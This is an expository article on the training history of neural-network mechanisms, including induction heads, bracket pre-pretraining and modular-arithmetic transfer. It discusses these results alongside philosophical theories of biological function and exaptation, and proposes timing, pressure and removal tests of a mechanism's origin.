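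### A precursor that may not be a prerequisite

A mechanism's precursor is what it developed from, while a prerequisite is something it would not have developed without. For someone who learned Spanish by way of Italian, Italian was a precursor but not a prerequisite, since many people learn Spanish without it.

Yin and Steinhardt's checkpoints suggest that many function vector heads in the Pythia models start as induction heads. But Şahin and colleagues' experiment shows that function vector heads can form without the usual burst of strong induction heads. That result weakens the 2022 hypothesis, since a model can learn to pick up tasks from examples without the sudden transition that seemed to mark the start of that ability.

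The experiment doesn't show that function vector heads can form without any induction, because the HAPAX model still had some. One of its heads reached an induction score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with 12 of the 128 heads in the ordinary model, and others had weaker scores. A single strong induction head might be enough to help function vector heads form.

Part of the induction mechanism also remains useful under HAPAX training. The loss excludes tokens that copying would predict correctly, but includes those it would predict incorrectly. If "Nadia" is next followed by "laughed", predicting "Okafor" still increases the loss, so a head that finds the earlier "Okafor" and lowers its score is useful. Six of the ten heads with the highest induction scores in the HAPAX model lowered the score of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model. The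 training suppressed copying much more than it suppressed the search for a matching position, and function vector heads may inherit exactly that search.

A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored the loss on tokens the model could predict by copying a similar token, such as the same word with a space in front. This excluded 52.5% of tokens from the loss and reduced accuracy on repeated random sequences by 89%. The model still named 29.1% of capitals, about as many as the ordinary model. Its overall accuracy fell to 10.9%, or 12.8% when the examples didn't include the answer, but this doesn't show that induction was necessary, because the model had also lost more than half of its training signal.

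The main comparison uses one training run of each kind, and both models get only about a fifth of the answers right. Two more pairs of runs from different starting weights gave similar results, though on different hardware and with different numerical precision. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters also gave similar results, with HAPAX scoring 25.2% and the ordinary model 23.0%. The billion-parameter runs also stopped at step 19,900, soon after the point where function vector heads appeared in Yin and Steinhardt's data. If strong induction heads help function vector heads improve later in training, these runs were too short to show it.

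Another result from Şahin and colleagues raises the possibility that induction heads are not even precursors of function vector heads. They took a model with random weights and gave its later layers information about previous tokens from a partly trained copy. The highest induction score rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the three highest-scoring heads were also among the five best induction heads in the finished model. Some heads therefore seem to start out with a slight tendency to match repeated tokens. If the same tendency makes a head more likely to become a function vector head, a head could become an induction head and then a function vector head without the first role having led to the second.

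The two models that Şahin and colleagues trained could help settle this because they began with identical weights, so researchers can compare them head by head. They could identify the function vector heads in each finished model and trace them back through the checkpoints saved every 100 steps. If the same heads became function vector heads in both models, but went through a strong induction phase only in the ordinary one, their starting weights would explain their final role better than the induction phase does. If different heads took on the role in each model, and those in the ordinary model were mostly former induction heads, induction would be much more likely to have shaped which heads changed.

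## Networks trained first on an artificial task

A network trained on ordinary text learns copying, grammar and many other skills at once, so even checkpoints can leave doubt about what a head first developed for. Experimenters can remove much of that doubt by training a network with random weights on an artificial task first, then switching to English or to another kind of arithmetic. Any mechanism that training has built before the switch must have formed for the artificial task.

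### Brackets before English

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu and colleagues trained language models briefly on artificial languages before ordinary pretraining, a stage that researchers call pre-pretraining. The language that helped most consists only of brackets. Every opening bracket must close eventually, but brackets of different types may cross:

( [ { ] ) }

After the first four symbols, the round and curly brackets are still open, so either may close next, but a square bracket may not. To predict which brackets may close, the model has to relate closing brackets to opening ones that may be far back. English has similar dependencies. In "The keys that the guard carries are heavy", the verb "are" depends on "keys", with another subject and verb between them.

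Training 160-million-parameter models on brackets for 500 steps, then on web text for 10,000 steps, lowered the final loss from 3.780 to 3.741. Replacing the brackets with extra web text lowered it only to 3.754, and replacing them with random numbers raised it to 3.798. Strings that matched the brackets' short-range statistics but did not follow their rule also worked less well than real brackets. The models trained on brackets first picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 71.8% of the time, compared with 71.0% for models trained without brackets, a difference within the reported uncertainty.

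The researchers then trained a model with a billion parameters. Trained only on web text, it reached its final loss after 1.63 billion tokens. When it was first trained on about 30 million tokens of brackets, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. The researchers ran each version once.

### Whether English depends on the bracket heads

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the model kept using what it had learned from brackets. After the bracket stage, they used a pruning algorithm to find the half of the attention heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the full network on English. After that, they kept only those heads and replaced the output of every other head with its average.

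The pruned model predicted English and judged grammar better than models that kept a random half of the heads (p far below 0.001). A model that kept only the other half, the heads that had mattered least for brackets, also did poorly. The bracket heads alone did not match the full network, so the network also uses other heads for English. Pruning harmed judgements about word forms more than judgements about sentence structure and meaning, as we would expect if the bracket heads mainly track structure.

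This is clearer evidence of a change of use than the studies of Llama or GPT-2 provide, because this network was trained only on brackets before it was trained on English. The bracket training cannot have shaped the heads for English, yet the network's performance on English later depended on them.

The random starting weights could still explain part of the result. Some heads may start with weights that suit both brackets and English, and would then become important for English even without the bracket stage. To test this, one could train the same starting network on English alone and then keep the same half of the heads.

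### Whether the heads still do the same job

The pruning test shows that the heads matter but doesn't show what they do. A head that linked closing brackets to opening ones might now link verbs to their subjects, which would be recruitment. Alternatively, training on English might have repurposed the head, because a trained head was easier to adapt than a randomly initialized one.

Some evidence suggests that training on English changes what the model learned from brackets. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) kept testing models on brackets after switching the training data to English, and the models' bracket predictions began to get worse immediately. When brackets instead made up 5% of every batch throughout training, the models kept getting better at predicting them.

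Worse predictions don't prove that the heads changed, since training on text without brackets no longer rewards a model for giving them high scores. Stern and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain the result, because models trained first on computer code also got worse at code, even though English uses many of the same tokens. But Jain and colleagues' counting networks failed at their old task while the counter was still intact, and something similar could have happened here. Freezing the attention heads and retraining only the input and output layers on brackets would be a better test of whether the heads changed.

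In an older study, *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2024) identified heads by their operation from the start. They trained T5, which was already pretrained on text, to rearrange sentences according to coded instructions. An instruction might be to put the object first. They found heads that attended from an object to the instruction for objects, and similar heads for other grammatical roles.

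The model was then fine-tuned on ten new rearrangement tasks, with the instructions replaced by numbers that it had to learn. Blocking the relevant heads from reading these numbers reduced accuracy by 30 percentage points on average, while blocking random heads of the same type reduced it by less than one point. The learned numbers also largely matched the codes for the correct instructions, so the heads were probably reading them the same way they had read the instructions.

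These tasks were very similar to the earlier training, but the heads also mattered when Lindemann and colleagues fine-tuned the model to turn active sentences into passive ones. With 100 examples, the model converted 57.9% of sentences correctly, compared with 40.2% for ordinary T5. The extra training did not improve accuracy on a task that moved the emphasis to a verb, and blocking the heads on that task did no more damage than blocking random ones.

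The bracket heads may become less important even if they initially keep performing the same operation. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* that two heads control subject-verb agreement early in Pythia-1B's training, but a different head controls it later.

### How reliable the benefit is

Several studies in 2026 tried to reproduce the benefit of bracket training, with mixed results. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, tested small models in six languages, with four kinds of bracket training and two tokenizers. They ran each of the 48 combinations three times. Bracket training helped in all three runs for 20 combinations and hurt in all three for six. In the other 22, the result depended on the random seed. English had the most consistent gains, in seven of its eight combinations. The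 tokenizer also mattered, as only five of the 20 consistent gains came with the tokenizer that split each bracket's numerical code into separate digits.

Stern and colleagues found that part of the apparent benefit of training first on an artificial task can come from a weak baseline. They reproduced an earlier result in which first training a language model on patterns from a simulated grid of cells improved its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 5.4%. Changing only the scale of the token representations' random starting values improved the ordinary model, which had no grid training, by 9.0% and removed the difference between the two models.

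With a well-chosen starting scale, training first on brackets still helped models that saw only 50 or 100 million tokens of English, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens. Training first on artificial data also never gave a lower loss than training only on English with the same total compute, even when the English-only model was trained on the same 100 million tokens repeatedly.

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, reached a more favourable conclusion by comparing benchmark scores instead of loss. A 3-billion-parameter model trained first on brackets averaged 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of ordinary training, slightly above the 62.0 that a model without bracket training averaged after 84 billion. Some advantage remained at 7 billion parameters. However, they did not vary the scale of the starting weights,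 so their baseline may have the weakness that Stern and colleagues identified.

Yamaguchi and colleagues also doubt that grammar explains the benefit. Training on brackets first gave a stable improvement in grammar in only one of 12 combinations of model size and training text, but in seven it gave a stable improvement in repeating a list from earlier in the text. They conclude that the models learn to retrieve information from far back in the text. If so, the bracket heads may support syntax because it also requires finding an earlier word.

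### An induction circuit that survives a reset

*What Survives the Reset* (November 2026) traces a benefit of earlier training to particular attention heads. Fittschen and colleagues first trained 127-million-parameter models on English, German, Turkish, part-of-speech tags (labels such as "noun" in place of the words) or brackets. They then replaced the tokenizer and reset the token representations and output layer to random values, keeping only the trained attention heads and MLP layers. Finally, they trained every model on new English text.

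After training on 10 million words of this English, a model first trained on English had 45% lower perplexity than a model with no first stage. The reduction was 35% for a first stage on German, 37% for Turkish, 20% for part-of-speech tags and 11% for brackets. German and Turkish gave most of the advantage that English did, so that advantage could not come mainly from knowledge of English.

Models trained first on a natural language or on tags formed induction heads, which complete repeated patterns, during the first stage, but models trained first on brackets did not. Three runs of the English stage from the same first-stage model ended with induction heads in nearly the same places. Three runs without a first stage had no induction heads in common, even though they began with identical attention and MLP weights. The first stage therefore determined where these heads would be.

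To test whether the heads caused the advantage, Fittschen and colleagues copied the network's first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into a network with random weights. They also gave those parts of the trained network new random weights. The table shows how much of the advantage from the first stage remained after 30 million words of English.

| Parts | Copied into a random network | Randomised in the trained network |
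|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| First layer and the six heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |
| The six heads alone | 15% | 59% |

The heads depend on the first layer because its MLP writes a constant signal at every position. Previous-token heads use this signal to attend one position back, regardless of the words. Randomising only the six heads still left 59% of the advantage, perhaps because the intact first layer made it easier for new ones to form.

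The copied weights might have contained other useful information about language, so the researchers also built an induction circuit by hand, using measurements of how the trained heads behaved but none of their weights. Starting from this circuit gave 102% of the advantage, slightly more than the trained network gave, so the advantage evidently came from the circuit's operation.

When both stages use English, the circuit keeps its task as well as its operation, so its reuse is not exaptation. The network trained first on tags is a better candidate for recruitment, because its circuit formed to complete repeated sequences of tags and later completed repeated words.

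The advantage faded as models without a first stage formed their own induction heads, between about 15 and 30 million words. After 300 million words, a first stage on English lowered perplexity by less than 1%, from 33.2 to 32.9, while a first stage on brackets lowered it to 32.2. The cause of the small but longer-lasting benefit from brackets is unknown. It can't be forming induction heads earlier, because networks trained first on brackets formed them no earlier than networks that started with random weights.

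### From addition to subtraction

Arithmetic tasks allow a more precise comparison, because researchers know which parts of the computation two tasks share. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained small networks on addition modulo 31, where sums wrap around to 0 after 30, so 20 + 15 gives 4.

The networks represent each number as an angle on a circle. If one step is 360°/31, or about 11.6°, then 20 is at 232° and 15 is at 174°. Together they make 406°, which is the same direction as 46°, the angle for 4. The networks also use other frequencies, in which each step is a multiple of 11.6°. At frequency k, the score for a possible answer c includes the term

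cos(2πk(a + b − c)/31)

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. At any one frequency, wrong answers close to the right one score almost as well, but summing the scores over several frequencies puts the right answer clearly ahead.

Subtraction can use the same angles. If A and B are the angles of the two numbers, then

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

cos(A − B) = cos A cos B + sin A sin B

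Subtraction uses the same components as addition but combines them differently, so a network that can add should already have much of what it needs to subtract.

Whether this helped depended on how the network had distributed the work among its neurons. Ordinary training left about a third of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer almost unused. Sager and colleagues produced a more even distribution by giving every neuron a training signal of the same strength. They measured the difference with

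effective number of neurons = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

where aⱼ is the strength of neuron j's outgoing connections. Four equally strong neurons count as four, while two equally strong neurons and two with no effect count as two. The concentrated networks had an effective number of about 154 and the distributed ones about 254. They used the same method of addition with similar accuracy, 99.8% and 97.6%.

The researchers then retrained both kinds of network on other operations, using ordinary training. The table shows how many epochs the networks needed to reach 90% accuracy on new problems.

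| New operation | From a concentrated network | From a distributed network | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
| Multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |

The concentrated network learned subtraction more than twice as fast as a new network, while the distributed one gained nothing. The idle neurons accounted for about two thirds of the concentrated network's advantage over the distributed one. When Sager and colleagues removed these neurons, the concentrated network could still add, but it needed 1,204 epochs to learn subtraction instead of 652. Fast transfer apparently depended on both the old frequencies and spare neurons for building new combinations of those frequencies.

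Spare neurons made no consistent difference when the network only had to relabel its answers, for example by adding 7 to every sum. Both kinds of network learned such tasks 2.3 to 6.6 times as fast as a new one, so the distributed network could reuse its old computation when the new task needed it unchanged. Its slow progress on subtraction doesn't mean it lacked the relevant frequencies, which is another reason not to treat learning speed as a test of whether a mechanism exists.

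By contrast, every network that had learned addition, including some with intermediate distributions, needed 1,800 to 2,020 epochs to learn multiplication, at least 50% more than a new network. The angles for addition are of little use here because multiplication becomes a sum of angles only if the nonzero numbers go round the circle in a different order, such as one beginning 1, 3, 9, 27, 19, where each number is three times the one before (3 × 27 = 81, which is 19 modulo 31). Training probably took longer because it had to undo the old arrangement. Starting from an unrelated task would show whether the angles caused the delay or whether any earlier training would have done so.

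### When earlier training helps and when it hinders

A mechanism from earlier training is most likely to speed up learning when the new task requires the operation it performs and the network has the capacity to learn whatever else the task requires. The benefit is temporary if a new network would soon form the same mechanism anyway, as happened with induction heads. Earlier training can hinder learning when it has committed the network to a representation that isn't useful for the new task.

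A network may also come to depend on an old mechanism that never gave it an advantage. Bracket heads could be essential to a finished English model even if the model would have learned English just as well without training on brackets first. Only a comparison with a model that skipped this first stage can show whether it helped.

Other cases where the first task hurt later learning are harder to explain. Hu and colleagues found that training on brackets helped only up to a point, after which more of it made later learning worse. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that first training 3-billion-parameter models to remove duplicates from lists, so that 1 2 2 became 1 2, lowered the models' later benchmark average by 7.2 percentage points. They suggest that this task doesn't teach a model to find a particular earlier position. That could explain why the task didn't help, but not why it lowered the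 average so much.

A first stage on natural language can hurt if it uses too little text. Fittschen and colleagues tried a first stage of only a million words of English, German or Turkish. After 10 or 30 million words of the main training, perplexity was 24% to 51% worse than with no first stage, and they don't know why. A first stage with 100 million words of the same languages helped at both points, so the choice of language was not the problem.

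## When a mechanism's current role explains its origin

The bracket heads later helped a network predict English, but that can't be why they formed, because the network had trained only on brackets at the time. The order of events is usually less clear, so a head's current role can be mistaken for the reason it formed. Philosophers of biology have argued since the 1970s about when a part's current role can explain why it exists. Much of the argument concerns what it means for a part, such as an organ, to have a function.

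### Two accounts of function

In *Functions* (1973), the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. This explanation seems backwards, since an effect comes after its cause. Karen Neander and others solved the problem with the selected effects theory, under which a trait's function is whatever natural selection favoured it for.

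In a 2024 defence of the theory, the philosopher Garson gives the example of zebra stripes. Biting flies tend not to land on stripes, so striped zebras left more offspring than unstriped ones. Zebras today have stripes partly because stripes deterred flies in the past.

The theory also explains how a part can fail at its function. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, pointed out that pumping is still a diseased heart's function even if it can't pump. On her definition, a thing usually gets its function by being a copy of earlier things that did the same job, and by existing partly because they did it. It can also inherit a function from whatever produced it. Millikan accepted the strange consequence that if scattered molecules happened to form an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would have no function, because it would have the wrong history.

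Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that a part's function helps explain what a larger system can do, not why the part is there. For example, the body can carry oxygen to its tissues partly because the heart can pump. On this account, a part has the function of doing F, relative to an analysis of some ability of the system, if the part can do F and the analysis correctly explains that ability partly by the part's capacity to do F. The part's history is irrelevant. Cummins imagined a stone that fell from a ruined building and stuck in a mosaic. Local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries, so it works as a sundial, but its shadow doesn't explain why it is there.

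Circuit research measures functions in Cummins's sense, meaning what a component contributes to a capacity of the system that contains it. Garson, following Neander, accepts that biologists use the word "function" in more than one sense. The danger is treating a contribution found by ablation as an explanation of the mechanism's origin.

Even a selected effect doesn't fully explain a mechanism's origin. Cummins noted that the need for circulation doesn't explain why an animal has a heart instead of some other pump. Similarly, the benefit of copying may explain why some head in a network learns to copy, but not which one. For example, Fittschen and colleagues' models without a first stage formed their induction heads in different places.

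### Recent selection and mechanisms that survive fine-tuning

Selection may favour a trait for one effect at first and for another later. Peter Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory (1994) defines a trait's functions as the effects that explain why selection has recently maintained it. By this definition, the function of flight feathers is flight, even if selection first favoured feathers for a different effect.

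The head discussed earlier copied names in stories and, after fine-tuning, from contracts. If fine-tuning kept the head because it named the right party, then on Godfrey-Smith's modern history view its function is now to copy names from contracts. Gould and Vrba would call it an exaptation, because it did not form for that role. The two descriptions agree about what happened, but function in Godfrey-Smith's sense explains why the head persists, while exaptation concerns why it formed.

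The choice matters more when training makes a model worse. After Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 on corrupted data, for example, its name movers raised the score of the wrong name. The name movers are malfunctioning if their function is still the one they formed for, but working well if recent training determines their function.

One objection to the modern history view is that a trait can persist without recent selection, simply because no alternative has arisen. Mechanisms can easily survive fine-tuning in this way. If a weight has no effect on the new task, its gradient is zero and it stays the same.

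Many training runs also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With a learning rate η and a decay setting λ, a weight that receives no other push shrinks over t steps from w₀ to about

w₀ · exp(−ηλt)

Suppose the weight decay coefficient λ is 0.1. An unused weight keeps 99.9% of its size over a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps with learning rate η = 0.00001, but only about 5% over a pretraining run of 100,000 steps with η = 0.0003. A mechanism that lasts through most of such a pretraining run has therefore probably remained useful, but surviving a short fine-tuning run is almost no evidence of use.

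Researchers could test whether fine-tuning maintains a mechanism by disturbing it slightly and continuing to train. Suppose one weight affects the loss through ½(w − 1)² and another has no effect on it. When both weights equal 1, both gradients are zero, so the gradients don't show which weight affects the loss. If researchers move both weights to 0.9, further training moves the first back towards 1 and leaves the second at 0.9.

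### Whether every adaptation began as an exaptation

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Daniel Dennett argued that Gould and Vrba's distinction collapses because selection works on existing parts, so every adaptation, traced back far enough, developed from something with a different use or no use. In *Sex and Death* (1999), Sterelny and Griffiths give the example of bones in the mammalian ear, which were once jaw bones.

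The objection seems even stronger for networks. All of a transformer's heads exist before training starts, with random weights, so every mechanism made of heads develops from parts that once did nothing useful.

A feature is an exaptation relative to a particular stage. The bracket heads' use in English is an exaptation relative to the end of the bracket stage, even though they were random before that stage.

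A saved checkpoint identifies a stage of training exactly. But ordinary pretraining has no obvious stages, so a researcher who calls a head exapted has to specify which training step they are comparing it against. Suppose a head does induction at step 1,000 and has become a function vector head by step 20,000. Its final role is an exaptation relative to the checkpoint at step 1,000 but not relative to the one at step 20,000.

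Sterelny and Griffiths raise a different objection, questioning why the first of many selection pressures should decide what counts as an adaptation. Biologists value the concept because it explains why the traits around us exist, which depends on more than how they first arose. Flight, for example, is surely a large part of why birds still have feathers. This is a good reason to study why traits persist as well as how they originated, but a later use still can't explain why a trait first appeared.

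### Abilities that come free

A mechanism may be able to do a second task before anything favours it for doing so. In *The potential for non-adaptive origins of evolutionary innovations in central carbon metabolism*, Hosseini and Wagner (2016) point out that individual examples can't show whether this could be common, because that depends on what a whole system could do.

Barve and Wagner (2013) studied this potential by simulating metabolism, the network of chemical reactions that turns food into the materials of a cell. They generated networks from random sets of known reactions, requiring only that each network could make everything a cell needs from one particular source of carbon, such as glucose. They then tested each network on other carbon sources, using 50 sources in all.

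Metabolic networks required to live on one nutrient could typically live on several others too. In the most extreme case, a network chosen only for its ability to live on glucose could live on 44 others. This is plausible because nutrients share chemical pathways. For example, a network that turns glucose into pyruvate on the way to making other substances may be able to start from pyruvate instead.

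These abilities are only potential exaptations, because being able to live on pyruvate doesn't help a cell that never encounters it. GPT-2 Medium's inhibition heads are similar, since they could help with colours but normally don't.

Complex abilities can also evolve through steps that are each useful. *Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion* (2016) supports this with simulations of the bacterium *E. coli*, a reconstruction of how bacteria gained genes, and a laboratory experiment. In the experiment, evolving to use one nutrient made it much easier for the bacteria to adapt to another. A reaction that selection favoured because it helped a cell use one nutrient would still be an exaptation if the cell's descendants later used it for another. The disagreement is about whether new abilities usually begin as by-products or as parts with an earlier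 use.

### Whether gradient descent selects

Philosophers developed these theories mainly for living things. A network in training has no offspring, and developers usually train one network at a time, so there is no population in which better networks replace worse ones. Training changes each weight directly:

change in w = −η · ∂L/∂w

If raising a weight slightly would lower the loss L, training raises the weight. If raising it would increase the loss, training lowers it.

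In one respect, gradient descent explains origins better than natural selection does. Cummins argued that natural selection can't explain why a particular animal has a particular organ. Mutations change a genetic plan regardless of what the new organ will do, and the organ's success has no effect on the plan. In his words, "natural selection cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set". Gradient descent does alter the plan, because a head's effect on the loss helps determine the next change to that same head. That effect can therefore help explain why this particular network has the head.

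*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training can give weights functions much as evolution gives functions to organs, because training tends to retain configurations that reduce error. It also argues that, although mutations are random and weight changes are not, this difference is irrelevant to function because both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

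In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) presents a more general theory. He argues that selection needs features that vary randomly, states that last for different lengths of time, and enough continuity for each state to last about as long as recent ones, but not a population or reproduction. For example, someone trying one random combination per second on a lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters would need about 10²⁵ years to find the right phrase. If each correct letter stayed in place once found, the search would take about 10 minutes, even with a single lock.

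Arthur lists neural networks as an example of cumulative selection, but gradient descent fits the conditions only loosely because it doesn't vary the weights at random. Arthur defines an adaptation as a feature value that makes a state last longer. But in a network, a bad solution can last a long time just because the gradient there is small, so persistence alone is weak evidence that a mechanism is useful.

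Garson still requires a population, but not reproduction. Neurons don't reproduce, but some outlast others because of what they do, and he thinks this is enough to give them functions. But hard rocks also outlast soft ones on a beach, and nobody thinks their hardness has a function. To exclude such cases, Garson requires that the members of the population affect one another's chances of lasting. His critics reply that rocks in a tumbler also meet this condition. Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, argues against extending the theory to things that don't reproduce.

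Attention heads affect one another's development. Once one head copies names well, less error remains, so the gradient that would have built a second name-copying head shrinks. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares the random starting weights to natural variation, from which gradient descent amplifies the useful patterns. RL is closer to ordinary selection than this, because its updates make the better of several answers more likely.

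A population may not be necessary. Buller distinguishes a strong version of the historical theory of function from a weak one, which he prefers. The weak version requires only that a trait's past effects contributed to its continued existence, not that the trait beat rivals. A single network could meet that requirement. Millikan's idea of inherited functions offers another way to avoid requiring a population. Developers use a training program to lower the loss, and the program does so by shaping heads. The heads could therefore inherit the function of lowering the loss, but then every head would have the same very general function.

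Deciding what training selects for is harder. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that pretraining may, in limited domains, select for internal states that represent things in the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* takes the narrower view that features in pretrained models represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs as expressed in text. Biologists face the same problem with toads. Toads' brains respond to small, dark, moving objects because toads with these responses caught more flies. If nearly all such objects were flies, past success can't show whether selection favoured detecting flies or detecting small, dark, moving objects.

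Researchers can investigate a mechanism's origin without a full theory of function. They can describe its role as a kind of prediction, such as completing a repeated name, and ask whether errors on those predictions caused the weight changes that built the mechanism. The answer doesn't depend on whether gradient descent counts as selection.

### Two weights with two histories

A toy example shows why the finished network may not contain the answer. This network, which exists only as an illustration, has two weights:

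y = v · w · x

Training first teaches it to output x and then to output 2x. If a is the number by which the network should multiply x, and x² averages 1, the loss is

L = ½(vw − a)²

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Here it changes the weights at the rates

dv/dt = (a − vw)w

dw/dt = (a − vw)v

Both weights start at 0.1 and follow the same rule, so they stay equal. On the first task, a = 1, and w rises from 0.1 to 1. On the second, a = 2, and w rises from 1 to √2, or about 1.41. The first task accounts for 0.90 of the total increase of 1.31, and the second accounts for 0.41.

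Now suppose the same network trains only on the second task. It again ends with v = w = √2, because v · dv/dt always equals w · dw/dt, which keeps v² − w² constant during training. From this starting point, the final weights depend only on the last value of a, so no ablation or patching experiment on the finished network could reveal whether it had ever learned to output x.

These networks have the same weights but different histories, so they are a real version of Millikan's accidental double. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a similar case, Donald Davidson's Swampman, and recommends Nicholas Shea's theory of representation, which relaxes many of the usual evolutionary requirements. That theory may be a good way to decide what a state represents, but it can't help with claims about origin, because those are claims about history.

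The first task was part of the history and made the second task quicker to learn, but it was not necessary for the result. The product vw comes within 1% of 2 after about 1.15 units of time when w starts at 1, compared with 2.47 when w starts at 0.1.

The example also shows that gradient descent can't build a mechanism, however useful it would eventually be, unless its parts have some effect along the way. If both weights started at zero, neither would ever change, because changing one has no effect while the other is zero.

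Learning tasks in the wrong order does more harm in larger networks. In Sager and colleagues' experiments, networks that had first learned addition learned multiplication more slowly than new networks did. Different training histories will often leave different weights, but researchers can't rely on those differences to reconstruct a network's history.

### Three tests of origin

To show that a role explains why a mechanism formed, researchers need evidence from three tests:

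1. Timing: the role already existed when the mechanism formed.
2. Pressure: the mechanism's effect on the loss in that role drove its formation.
3. Removal: without that pressure, the mechanism doesn't form, or forms differently.

Checkpoints can show when a mechanism appeared. But a by-product can appear at the same time as the mechanism that training favours, so timing alone can't establish that a mechanism's current role explains its origin.

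The pressure test is possible because the loss is an average over examples, so the gradient is too. At each checkpoint, researchers can calculate how much of the push on a weight comes from each kind of example. Suppose the toy network trains on an equal mixture of the two tasks from the start. When w is 0.1, the second task provides about two thirds of the upward push. Training ends at w = √1.5, or about 1.22, where the first task pushes w down and the second pushes it up by the same amount. Researchers therefore have to measure the push while the mechanism is forming.

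For the removal test, researchers train the network again without the relevant part of the loss. They also need a control run with the same amount of training signal removed at random, since less training could weaken any mechanism.

In the original two-stage example, the first task passes the timing and pressure tests for most of the increase in w. It fails the removal test, because w ends at 1.41 without that task. The first task was therefore dispensable, but it still explains most of the increase in the original run. A role that passes only the timing and pressure tests can explain how a mechanism arose. If the role also passes the removal test, the mechanism depended on it.

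Testing why a mechanism persists requires a separate experiment that starts from the finished mechanism. Researchers would remove the examples that use it and continue training, to see whether it fades faster than it does when those examples remain. The name-copying head, for example, might have formed through training on stories but persisted because of training on contracts.

### Applying the tests to induction heads

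Induction heads, whose role here is to predict repeated text, are a good case for all three tests because researchers have both followed their development and changed the training.

They pass the timing test because they appear near step 1,000 in the Pythia models, and ordinary text contains repeated names and phrases from the start of training.

The evidence for pressure is indirect but fairly strong. Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress the heads directly and failed, as we would expect if the benefit of copying keeps pushing the network to build them. A direct test would be to calculate how much of the gradient on the heads before step 1,000 comes from tokens that copying predicts correctly.

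Training with HAPAX, which removes the reward for copying, produced far fewer strong induction heads, while ignoring random tokens during training left copying almost intact. The reward for copying therefore explains why strong induction heads form, although the search for an earlier match can develop without it.

Some induction heads later become function vector heads, which recognise a task from examples. This later role can't explain why such a head first learned to match repeated tokens, because heads with strong function vector scores hardly existed at training step 1,000. It may explain what the head outputs after attending to those tokens. To test this, one could train a model without the loss on tokens whose prediction depends on recognising a task, while keeping the loss on tokens that copying can predict. If the head kept copying and never became a function vector head, its later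 role would explain why it changes in normal training.

The evidence for the other cases is less complete.

| Mechanism or change | Current role | Was the role present at the time? | Did it drive the formation or change? | Does it occur without the role? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads trained on brackets | Predicting English | No | No | Yes |
| Induction circuit trained on part-of-speech tags | Completing repeated words | No | No | Yes |
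| Backtracking direction in Llama-3.1-8B | Triggering backtracking in the distilled model | No sign of it | Unlikely | Yes, it exists in the base model |
| Improvement in Goat's box-tracking heads | Tracking boxes | Yes, but no box problems in the new training | No | Yes |
| Shared heads in GPT-2 Medium | Naming colours | Unknown | Unknown | Not tested |

Goat's attention heads improved at a role they already had before the arithmetic training, even though that training never rewarded it. This shows why testing when a role appeared should be separate from testing whether training rewarded it.

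The table covers origins, but some of these roles may still explain why a mechanism persists. For example, training on English might have preserved the bracket heads. To test this, researchers could take the network at the end of the bracket stage and train one copy on English and another on random tokens, with the same weight decay. If the heads' original operation faded at the same rate in both copies, training on English did not preserve it. If it lasted much longer in the English copy, training on English would help explain why the mechanism persists.
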